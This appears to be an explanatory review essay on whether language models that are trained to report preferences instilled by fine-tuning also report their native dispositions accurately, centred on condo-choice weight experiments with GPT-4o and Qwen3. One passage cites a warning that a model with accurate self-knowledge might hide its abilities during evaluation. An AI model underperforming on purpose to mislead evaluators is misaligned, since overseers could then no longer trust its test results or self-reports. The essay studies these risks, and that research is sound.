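# Do language models trained to report instilled behaviors also report their native dispositions accurately?

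## What is a native disposition, and why study instilled ones first?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from huge collections of existing text. Anyone can ask a model whether it takes risks, whether it treats job applicants alike, or how much a high ceiling matters when it recommends a condo. The model will usually answer fluently, but it is much harder to tell whether the answer is correct, because for most of a model's tendencies nobody has known correct answers to compare it with.

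Researchers can get around this by training an artificial preference into a model, so that they know what it is, and then asking the model to describe it. Some also train the model to give correct descriptions. It remains unclear whether a model that reports these artificial tendencies well also accurately reports the ones it already had.

### Where a model's tendencies come from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model. They can train it further on a smaller, chosen set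 of examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward the outputs they want and penalize the others (reinforcement learning), often using human ratings.

Outside researchers can fine-tune a finished model too. Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many of them use the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). They freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, whose effect is added to that of the originals. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, the smallest possible adapter, called "rank 1", is the product of one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used adapters, some as small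 as a single rank-1 matrix, to give models new behaviors and then studied what the models said about them.

### Native and instilled dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. The term comes from psychology, where it means the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*). A single answer does not reveal a disposition, so researchers have to measure it over many cases. They can measure it as a rate (how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects), as a pattern of choices, or as an attribute weight, which is how strongly one feature of an option, such as a condo's ceiling height, counts in the model's choices. Attribute weights are different from the network's internal weights, which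 are the strengths of its connections.

A native disposition comes from pretraining and ordinary post-training, without an experimenter choosing it. For example, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and asked whether each candidate should get a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to the White-coded names about two percentage points more often. The models released from 2024 onward showed either no clear gap or a gap in the other direction. Developers probably didn't choose these results, and measuring them took about 24,000 pairs per model.

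An instilled disposition is one that researchers chose and put into a model, usually by fine-tuning. The standard example is risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries.

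The line between instilled and native dispositions is a little blurry, because developers also shape models deliberately in post-training. A company that rewards polite answers has in a sense chosen politeness, but it has not chosen how often the model will be polite to a rude customer at the end of a long conversation. For the purpose of testing a model's reports, a disposition is native if nobody fixed its true value beforehand, so that someone has to measure it.

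A self-report is what a model says about its own behavior when asked, without seeing that behavior in the same conversation. Without this restriction, a model that had just picked ten small condos could infer from those choices that it prefers small condos, as any observer could. Transfer is a gain in reporting accuracy on dispositions that the self-report training did not cover. For example, training a model to describe its instilled condo preferences might also make it describe its hiring habits more accurately.

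### Three things to ask a model about itself

Questions about the self differ in what a correct answer would require, and research on "introspection" in language models mixes several of them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a model asked how it would answer a particular prompt could get this right by self-simulation. It computes the response it would have given, then extracts the feature the question was about. The model then knows its output, but it need not know what produced that output.

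One can also ask what caused a single decision. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. If the model chose that diagnosis because the user had hinted at it, an accurate explanation would mention the hint. A tester can check the explanation by removing the hint and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of explanation counterfactual because it compares two nearly identical inputs that lead to different behavior.

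One can also ask how the model tends to behave across situations. Pres and colleagues call the answer a property description because it summarizes what many outputs have in common. One of their examples is "my accuracy on math questions is about 70%". Questions about dispositions are all of this kind, and they are the main subject from here on.

A model that accurately reports its behavior on single prompts may still misreport its general dispositions, so the two need separate tests. For example, it might correctly report that a hint swayed one diagnosis but be unable to report how often hints sway its diagnoses. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest a possible reason why predicting an answer to a single prompt could be easier than describing a general tendency. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already carries information about the reply it is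 about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a stated answer. A rate over thousands of situations may not be represented anywhere in that activity. It would then exist only in the weights that produce the behavior. Separate tests are needed even if this hypothesis is wrong.

To score a description of a disposition, researchers compare the values the model reports with the behavior they measured, called the behavioral ground truth, usually by computing the correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that reported values rise in a perfect straight line with measured ones, 0 means no straight-line relation, and −1 means that reported values fall in a perfect straight line as measured ones rise. Because r measures only whether the two move together, a model that reported exactly half of each of its true rates would still score +1. Blandfort and Pawar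 therefore also compute the average size of the errors and whether the reports tend to be too high or too low.

### Why start with tendencies that researchers made

An experimenter who instills a disposition knows the intended answer from the start. Fine-tuning does not always work perfectly, so a careful experimenter still checks the model's choices afterward to see what it learned.

The experimenter can also choose the instilled preference at random, which is probably the larger advantage. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could correctly report "I prefer high ceilings" from what it has read about people, without any self-knowledge. Its training text may even describe how such models choose. Plunkett and colleagues therefore drew their attribute weights at random between −100 and +100, so a model was as likely to learn to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with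 high ceilings. The fine-tuning examples showed only choices, never the weights. A model can't infer a randomly chosen preference from common sense, so an accurate report has to draw on something that the fine-tuning changed in the model.

The drawback of this convenience is that the fine-tuning that creates a behavior may also create the matching description. Plunkett and colleagues concede that, at the least, the training that made the risk-seeking models take risks also inclined them to call themselves risk-seeking. If so, the accurate report is a by-product of short, concentrated training on one theme. Native dispositions formed over a vastly longer training run, mixed up with everything else the model learned and alongside a great deal of text about what AI assistants are like. Even if a path from behavior to description exists for instilled tendencies, there is no particular reason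 to assume that it also exists for native ones.

An experiment on instilled dispositions can show that accurate self-report is possible under favorable conditions. We need evidence that this accuracy transfers to native dispositions before we can draw conclusions about a model as its developer released it.

### Why the native ones matter

Nearly all the model dispositions that people outside a laboratory want to know about are native. An employer who screens résumés with a language model, for example, wants to know what biases it came with. Gao and colleagues note that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its AI-powered screening discriminates. An audit like Gao and colleagues' covers one decision and a handful of traits. If a model could reliably report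 its own biases, auditors would at least know where to look first.

Self-reports appeal to safety researchers for similar reasons. Developers test models before release, but Blandfort and Pawar observe that the tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model will encounter. Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are hard to build and difficult to measure faithfully. Where no test exists, it is easy and tempting to ask the model what it would do. Plunkett and colleagues hope that better self-reports could reveal dangerous influences on a model's choices, such as a drive to gain power. But self-knowledge helps an overseer only if the model also reports honestly, and Bozoukov and colleagues warn that a model with an accurate picture of its own behavior might be better at hiding its abilities during an evaluation.

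Self-reports also matter for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic's model Claude sometimes reports loneliness between conversations. Robert Long, who founded Eleos AI to study such questions, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that we should not dismiss AI models' welfare claims, but that there are reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?" One way to make progress is to start with claims that can be checked against behavior. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) does this by comparing what models say they prefer with what they choose in a virtual environment, including when the choice carries a cost or a reward. If a model wrongly predicts which option it will choose, its reports of loneliness deserve less trust.

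### The proposal by Perez and Long

The idea of training models to report on themselves, and relying on that training to transfer, comes largely from Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. We find out whether people are in pain mainly by asking them, and Perez and Long, who were concerned with welfare, wanted to know whether asking a machine the same question could ever be informative.

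They thought that self-reports from the models of the time were uninformative. A model may say "I am in pain" because people wrote that sentence in its training text, or deny being conscious because human raters rewarded the denial. Neither statement depends on what is going on inside the model.

Their remedy begins with questions that have checkable answers, such as how accurately the model can answer questions on a given topic, whether it can take images as input, and which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. Developers would train a model on many such questions while holding back whole categories for testing. If the model also did well on the held-back categories, especially ones quite unlike the training questions, that would be some reason to think it had learned to apply concepts to itself in general. Developers could then ask it questions that nobody can check, about desires,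 pain and consciousness, and give the answers some weight.

Perez and Long saw that a model might answer questions about itself correctly without introspecting, and much of their proposal concerns how to prevent that. They suggest removing text that would give away the answers from the training data, and keeping the model from generating many outputs and drawing conclusions from them. They also propose training a second copy of the model, as a control, to answer ordinary factual questions truthfully, including general versions of the self-questions (such as the average accuracy on SAT math questions instead of "your" accuracy). If both copies were then equally likely to claim a desire, the training in self-report would have added no evidence.

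Many of the checkable questions Perez and Long list concern the model as it already is, such as its accuracy on a topic. Researchers began using instilled dispositions later, as a large supply of questions with known answers, and Plunkett and colleagues present their experiments as a step toward the 2023 proposal. Native dispositions are a good way to test the hope behind that proposal. Nobody instilled them, so they resemble the states Perez and Long care about, but researchers can measure them with enough effort, which they cannot do for pain. If accuracy does not carry over from instilled preferences to native ones, it is hard to see why it would carry over to consciousness.

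Perez and Long write that they are not confident that self-reports can become reliable enough to be useful, and that someone who believes only living organisms can be conscious would learn nothing from a machine's testimony in any case. They also worry that the training could change what it is meant to reveal. For example, the users of a romantic chatbot might like to hear that it has preferences, while its developer also rewards truthfulness. The chatbot can satisfy both demands only by really having preferences, so the training may produce them. If the chatbot then reported having preferences, the report would be true of the trained model but weak evidence about the model before training. A report that it has none would still be informative, since this training could only have pushed it toward having them.

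## Can models report preferences that fine-tuning gave them?

In experiments published in January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave models various scenarios that offered a risky option and a safe one, and fine-tuned each model to pick the same kind every time. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the training examples never labeled which option was risky. Even so, when asked, models trained to take risks called themselves risk-seeking, and those trained to play safe reported a preference for safety. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and requesting a rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

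Wang and colleagues then looked for what the fine-tuning had changed. Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's output in some direction. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the fine-tuned adapter added almost the same vector whatever the input, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a single steering vector from scratch, without the adapter. With that vector alone, the model made the intended choices and described itself accordingly.

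Their explanation is that the model already had an internal representation of risk, which many of its behaviors draw on, and that fine-tuning only strengthened it. If so, the accurate self-report is less impressive than it looks. A general push toward "risk" would change both the model's choices and the word it picks when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. A harder test would use a preference that the model has no existing concept for.

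### A preference made of five numbers

Plunkett and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, most of them borrowed from fiction and myth. Each agent faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed in the same five attributes, and the agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The training data contained 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. Every example described two options and gave only the agent's pick, "A" or "B".

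Using characters kept the hundred preferences separate and avoided a conflict with post-training, which can teach models to deny having preferences of their own. A report about Macbeth's taste in condos describes how the model chooses when it plays Macbeth, though one could object that this is not a report about the model itself. The team has since found similar results without any characters.

For each of the five attributes, an agent subtracted the second option's value from the first's and divided the difference by the attribute's full range, which put all the attributes on a common scale. It then multiplied each result by its weight for that attribute and added up the five products. The agent chose the first option if the sum was positive and the second if it was negative. This is the same as scoring each option separately and picking the higher score.

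Here is an invented choice for Macbeth:

| Attribute | Weight | First condo minus second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 | 0.5 | +30 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.2 | −8 |
| Natural light | 20 | −0.4 | −8 |
| Walkability | −80 | 0.1 | −8 |
| Quiet | 10 | 0.3 | +3 |
| **Sum** | | | **+9** |

This Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and walkable neighborhoods, but the first condo is so much larger that he takes it anyway. If its ceilings were higher than the second's by 0.5 of the range instead of 0.2, the sum would be −3 and he would take the second. We can therefore infer little about the weights from a single choice, but many choices together narrow them down.

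### How to recover the weights from choices

To check what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for every agent, with each choice in a separate conversation. They then estimated the weights from these choices by logistic regression, a standard method for working out how several factors influence a yes-or-no outcome.

Logistic regression gives each attribute a coefficient, multiplies it by the difference between the options, and adds up the results. It then turns the sum, s, into a probability of choosing the first option:

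P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a large positive sum gives one close to 100%, and a large negative sum gives one close to 0%. Suppose the coefficients for Macbeth are 3, −2, 1, −4 and 0.5, which are the weights from the table divided by 20. The sum for the choice in the table is then 0.45, so the probability that he takes the first condo is about 61%. The fitting procedure searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. If a model keeps picking the condo with lower ceilings even when its other attributes are worse, the fitted coefficient for ceiling height is strongly negative.

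Only the relative sizes of the coefficients describe the preference. Doubling all five would describe an agent with the same tastes who follows them more consistently. Plunkett and colleagues included a mild assumption that the coefficients are not huge. Without it, the estimates for a perfectly consistent chooser could grow without limit.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, where researchers can see the probability the model gives to each answer. The regression used these probabilities instead of the model's choices. A 98% probability for option A is more informative about the model's weights than a 52% probability, even though the model would pick A in both cases.

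In the original experiment, fine-tuning worked well, though not perfectly. The learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

### What the models reported

The researchers then showed each model ten more pairs of options per agent, each in a new conversation. They told it to report how heavily it had weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to +100, instead of stating a decision. The pairs were meant to put the model in the position of someone deciding. The researchers averaged the ten answers, leaving out any that omitted or invented an attribute.

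The researchers compared these reports with the learned weights, because a model that has learned a preference imperfectly should describe the preference it actually has. The correlation was .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o-mini (.42 to .59). Squared, these correlations mean that the reports accounted for roughly 25 to 30% of the variation in the learned weights. The report about Macbeth would be right more often than not about whether he likes high ceilings, but could easily be wrong about how much he cares about them.

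Guessing may explain some of the models' accuracy. Common sense would not have helped them guess the random weights if they had learned those weights perfectly, but they had not, and any original preferences that remained could have made guesses more accurate. For example, if GPT-4o kept some of its original preference for large condos when it played Macbeth, its learned weight for floor area would be a mixture of the random target and that preference. A model that knew only that people like large condos would then score a little above zero.

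To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the untuned versions of both models and compared the answers with the weights the fine-tuned versions had learned. The correlation was .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's interval, .02 to .19, lies just above zero, so general knowledge may have helped it slightly, but .10 is far below the fine-tuned model's .54. The comparison also rules out the possibility that the models were repeating preference weights from their original training text, since the untuned models were trained on the same text.

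Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt most claims that language models introspect, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They agree that the models could not have inferred the weights from common sense or from their own earlier answers. They add that an outsider could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did, by sampling many of a model's choices and running a regression. So the model has an advantage over an observer who sees only one conversation, but not necessarily over one who can sample many choices.

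### Fifty examples of correct reports

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to make the reports more accurate through introspection training, which is fine-tuning on examples of correct self-reports. They use the term without taking a position on whether the model looks inward. They trained the models that had already learned the 100 preferences on 50 examples, one for each of 50 agents. Each example paired the question about weights with the correct answer. The researchers then tested the models on the other 50 agents, repeated this with the halves swapped, and averaged the results.

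The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers in these examples, even though the learned weights would have described the models' behavior more exactly. The learned weights may have differed from the targets because of the models' original common-sense preferences, and the researchers did not want the training to succeed merely by teaching the models to report those preferences.

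The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini on agents the training had not covered. The 95% interval for the overall improvement was .16 to .29.

Surprisingly, 50 examples were enough. The researchers had drawn each agent's weights independently, so the correct answer about Macbeth's condos contains no information about Thor's refrigerators, and the examples could not have taught the models the answers for the other 50 agents. The models must already have contained that information after the first round of fine-tuning, and the second round made them better at expressing it. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, such as learning how to use the scale from −100 to +100.

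The same fine-tuning had also instilled the held-out preferences in the same models. Plunkett and colleagues tested native preferences in a third experiment. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later applied self-report training to many differently fine-tuned copies of one model.

People also make errors when reporting their own preferences. In a study by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between options with nine attributes and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of rental homes and .57 in a study of movies. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do.

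The comparison is loose, however. The participants had just made their choices and could remember them, whereas the models had no record of theirs. About half of the people in the rental studies had relied on a single attribute and could score close to 1 just by naming it. Excluding these people, the averages in those studies were .75 and .82. Morris and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for each person, while the figures for the models pool the weights of many agents.

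### Models learn to choose before they learn to report

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders cannot watch its reports change during fine-tuning. Atkinson and colleagues could do this with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters, but never trained them to report anything.

Models of all five sizes learned the target preferences well, with correlations of about .9 between learned and target weights, but their reports were much less accurate. Before any fine-tuning, every model except the smallest had reported its preferences better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both its choices and its descriptions of them. Fine-tuning replaced these common-sense preferences with random ones, and only the largest model's reports began to reflect the new ones. The reports of the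 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative correlations, so they tended to be the opposite of the models' actual preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

With some changes to the training settings, the largest model reported its preferences far more accurately, but only late in training. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, the correlation between its learned and target weights rose from .82 to .92, while the correlation between its reported and learned weights rose from .25 to .83. Anyone who had stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model could not describe its preferences.

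The delay did not appear in Google's Gemma-4 models. Accurate reports again appeared only at the larger of two sizes, with 31 billion parameters, where reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor throughout training. When the large Qwen3 model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, and a model that reasons first might work through some example choices and infer its preference weights from them.

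These results make it hard to generalize from one success. A model can follow a preference almost perfectly and still misdescribe it, and whether it does depends on its size, the training settings and the training length.

### Does the preference cause the report?

As with the risk-seeking models, the fine-tuning may have instilled the report along with the preference, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule this out. Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), because the training would then affect the report directly instead of through the preference. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky choices might have learned the sentence "I am risk-seeking" as a fact about itself, and would keep repeating it even if its choices later changed. Betley and colleagues had raised the same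 possibility, that behavior and report are "two different effects of the same training data".

The untuned-model control shows that the information came from the fine-tuning, but not whether the model's reports depend on its actual preferences or on a description stored during training. The distinction matters in practice because, as Morris and Plunkett point out, no training can store a description for every situation a model will meet. A model whose reports depended on its actual preferences would be more likely to be accurate in unfamiliar situations.

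Looking inside the models gives some evidence that choices and reports are connected. Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair had learned the same character's preference and chose well, but only one belonged to a model that reported accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was .34 for the accurate models and .08 for the inaccurate ones.

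They also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested it on the other. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the other models to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. So in the accurate models, the choices and the reports seem to draw partly on the same stored preference, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning taught the two entirely separately. But the two groups' scores overlap, so this method can't be used to determine whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Even if a model's choices and reports share a stored preference, the model may not be observing itself decide. Singh and colleagues note that it could simply be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences.

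Other experiments on risk-taking suggest that models' reports can differ from their choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights that they had not fine-tuned. They built some steering vectors from the models' own choices in two gambling games and others from descriptions of risk-loving people. They measured how far each vector shifted the models' play and their answers to personality questionnaires, using random vectors as a baseline.

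The vectors built from choices had a large effect on play in every model and both games, but their typical effect on questionnaire answers was no larger than chance could explain. The vectors built from descriptions shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and play in none.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose single vector changed both choices and self-descriptions. The most likely reason is that the vectors captured different things. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on many scenarios that had only risk in common. Kocielnik and colleagues built each choice vector from a single game, and it kept only about 7% of its effect in the other game, so it probably encoded something like "flip more cards" rather than a general taste for risk. A model may therefore describe itself accurately much more easily when training pushes it toward a broad concept it already has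 a word for than when training gives it a narrow habit.

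## Does training on instilled preferences improve reports of native ones?

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether introspection training also helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini report their native preferences. The models' reports became much more accurate, and this result is still the most direct evidence that accurate self-report can transfer from instilled dispositions to native ones.

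### A hundred new agents

Plunkett and colleagues gave each model 100 new agents, each with a new type of decision. For example, Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, chose between two cereals. The fine-tuning data included none of these agents, so the models had no instilled weights to follow and had to rely on their own ideas about what each agent would want.

Each model made 100 choices for every agent, twice as many as in the first experiment, and the researchers again estimated the weights by logistic regression. With five attributes per decision, this gave 500 native weights per model. The researchers asked each model to report these weights before and after introspection training. The training examples were correct reports for all 100 original agents, and none concerned the new ones.

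These are the correlations between reported and measured weights, next to the earlier results for instilled preferences:

| Model | Instilled, before training | Instilled, after training | Native, before training | Native, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .54 | .74 | .46 | .71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .50 | .75 | .40 | .70 |

The 95% interval for the overall improvement on native weights was .21 to .35, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its native weights before the training and half afterward. The gains on native weights were at least as large as those on instilled weights, but the models had twice as many training examples this time. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the models had learned something more general than how to repeat information from fine-tuning.

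### What "native" meant in this experiment

These preferences were native in that no experimenter had chosen them, but in most other respects they were very similar to the instilled ones. Plunkett and colleagues again used decisions between two options with five numerical attributes, and they asked for the weights in the same words and on the same scale. They acknowledge that they tested only choices of this kind, and they doubt that the training generalizes very far yet.

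A model's preference on behalf of Valjean is also an unusual disposition because it is a guess about a fictional character's taste, which depends on what the model knows about the novel and about cereal. An employer who wants to know whether a model favors certain job applicants is asking about a different kind of disposition, because the model may treat applicants unequally without any belief that would justify it.

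A smaller complication is that the researchers measured the native weights after the first round of fine-tuning, which had taught the models 100 sets of random preferences. That training never mentioned Valjean, but it may have changed how the models choose for characters in general. Strictly speaking, the results describe the fine-tuned models, not the ones OpenAI released.

### Common sense can predict native preferences

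In the first experiment, the weights were random, which kept a model from reporting them accurately by common-sense guessing. Native preferences lack this safeguard. GPT-4o's weights for Valjean probably reflect the same kinds of text that other large models were trained on. For example, most people prefer cheaper cereal, and a man who went to prison for stealing bread might care about price more than most. A model could report such weights fairly accurately by describing what anyone would expect of Valjean, without using any information about itself.

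Atkinson and colleagues gave this explanation for why their untuned Qwen3 models reported more accurately than chance, with larger models doing better. It could also explain GPT-4o's .46 before introspection training.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in another test of introspection. Earlier researchers had labeled sentences according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some labeled examples, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, did well. But the labels also tracked whether the sentences described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues made new labels that still came from the model's activity but no longer matched the ethical content, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always guessing the most common label.

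An invented example shows how well a model could score using common sense alone. Suppose that each native weight, w, is the sum of two unrelated parts: c, which most models and people share, and u, which is peculiar to this model. Suppose also that each part accounts for half of the variance in w. A reporter who knows c perfectly and knows nothing about u can only report c. If we set the variance of w to 1, the correlation between the reports and the weights is the covariance of c and w divided by the product of their standard deviations:

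r = 0.5 / (√0.5 × 1) = √0.5 ≈ .71

The example's correlation of .71 equals GPT-4o's score after training only because the example assumes that exactly half of the variance is shared. Plunkett and colleagues did not measure the real share. Still, a model could reach that correlation even if its reports contained no information about what distinguishes its preferences from anyone else's.

### How the score could rise without new self-knowledge

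Common sense explains a high score more easily than an increase after training, since the models presumably had about as much common sense before training as after. But the training may have taught them to express it in the right form.

The prompt asked how "heavily" the model had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model could reasonably take this as a question about importance and give noise a weight of 50, meaning that noise mattered. In the scoring, however, an attribute that the agent wants less of has a negative weight. One of the study's decisions had Jason Bourne choosing a central vacuum system. Here are some invented weights for it, with a report that makes this mistake:

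| Attribute | Measured weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Suction power | 60 | 60 |
| Noise level | −50 | 50 |
| Dirt capacity | 20 | 20 |
| Hose reach | 30 | 30 |
| Filtration efficiency | 40 | 40 |

The report has the size of every weight right and only one sign wrong, but its correlation with the measured weights is exactly 0. Correcting that sign would raise the correlation to 1. About half of the random weights in the training examples were negative, so the examples would have shown what the scale meant.

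Random error in the reports would also lower the score. In the earlier example, a model that knew only the shared part would score .46 instead of .71 if random error made up 58% of the variance in its reports. Training that removed this error would produce GPT-4o's whole gain without giving the model any new knowledge. Averaging several answers, as Plunkett and colleagues did, reduces random error but does not correct errors from misreading the scale.

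It is not clear whether the models made either mistake before the training. If they did, some of the improvement came from learning how to answer the question.

### Would another model have given the same report?

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing whether a model reports its own internal state better than another model with the same outside information, as it should if it has special access to that state. To apply this test to native preferences, researchers could give a second model the same introspection training, ask it about the same agents, and check whether GPT-4o's gain remains after subtracting the second model's answers. Plunkett and colleagues did not report this comparison.

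The researchers may already have the data for a first attempt, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported on the same 100 agents. For example, if sugar content is one attribute of Valjean's cereal, they could put the weights on a common scale and subtract GPT-4o-mini's measured weight for sugar from GPT-4o's, then do the same with the reported weights. Shared common sense would drop out of both differences. If GPT-4o weights sugar more heavily than GPT-4o-mini does, self-knowledge should lead it to report a higher weight too, but shared common sense would not. If introspection training improves self-knowledge, it should raise the correlation between the measured and reported differences.

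If the correlation did not rise, that might be because the two models are too similar. If they make nearly the same choices, most of the measured differences between them would be sampling error. A model from another developer would probably be a better comparison.

In other settings, comparisons between models have given mixed results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. Each model did this better than a second model trained on the same information, but the training did not carry over to related tasks. The LessWrong post *Training models to predict and explain…* reports no such advantage. After Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on exactly the same data to predict Qwen's behavior, Llama did so just as well as Qwen. Blandfort and Pawar tested a range of other behaviors without any training and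 found that the average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior far better than its self-report did (mean correlations of .53 and .04).

There is also some evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. Atkinson and colleagues cite *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) for the finding that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. GPT-4o's reports may therefore contain information that another model could not supply, but these studies can't show how much.

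### Reasons to think the gain is real

In the third experiment, the models' reports on the new agents improved. This would not have happened if the models had only memorized the original agents' weights or learned to retrieve what fine-tuning had stored.

The training also gave the models no reason to guess from common sense. The correct answers in the examples were random, so a model that answered with what people usually like would have had the direction wrong about half the time. Reports of native preferences improved even though such training could have made them worse by teaching the models that correct answers look arbitrary. This improvement is the best evidence that the models learned to report whatever weights guide their choices, random or sensible. It isn't conclusive, because a model with no instilled preference for Valjean could have learned how to use the scale and still fallen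 back on common sense.

The experiment also avoids an objection to the earlier ones, that fine-tuning may have instilled the preference and its description separately. This fine-tuning did not instill the native preferences, so it could not have supplied matching descriptions of them. Morris and Plunkett note in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that experiments on features a model already has face different obstacles. An obvious one is common sense, since pretraining text could have shaped the model's choices and its descriptions of them separately.

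Other training experiments suggest that models can learn to describe themselves from examples that are not exactly about them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behavior better than the behavior of the model it had learned to explain, but only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behavior. Plunkett and colleagues' examples may have met this condition, because the weights they used as correct answers were close to those the models had learned. Shenoy and colleagues report that an adapter trained only on copies of a model with implanted behaviors also produced accurate self-reports in the original model.

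Atkinson and colleagues' work suggests how such transfer could happen. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a Qwen3 model's 40 layers, the model reported its preferences much more accurately than when they fine-tuned all of them. When they trained only the later layers, the correlations were around zero or negative. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the information is stored early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms to put it into words. If so, introspection training might strengthen those mechanisms and improve reports of any preference stored early enough, including a native one. However, Atkinson and colleagues did not look for where native preferences are stored. They also included no introspection training, so their study does not replicate the third experiment, which still rests on two closely related OpenAI models.

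Even if GPT-4o's gain survived a comparison with another model, that would not show that GPT-4o introspects. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which people can answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could similarly report its weights for Valjean by thinking about Valjean. Because its choices depend on the same beliefs, the report could be accurate even where no other model shares those beliefs. Such reports would be good enough to predict the model's choices, but only when those choices follow from its views about the subject. A model that considers whether an applicant's name should matter will probably answer no, even if names do affect its decisions.

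## How can researchers establish what a model's native dispositions are?

Researchers have no record of a model's native dispositions to look up, as Plunkett and colleagues had for the weights they assigned to Macbeth. A developer's published guidelines describe how the company wants a model to behave, which may differ from how it behaves, and nobody can yet identify a tendency from the billions of numbers inside a network. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, note that practically all useful safety assessments are therefore behavioral, meaning that researchers put a model into various situations and record what it does.

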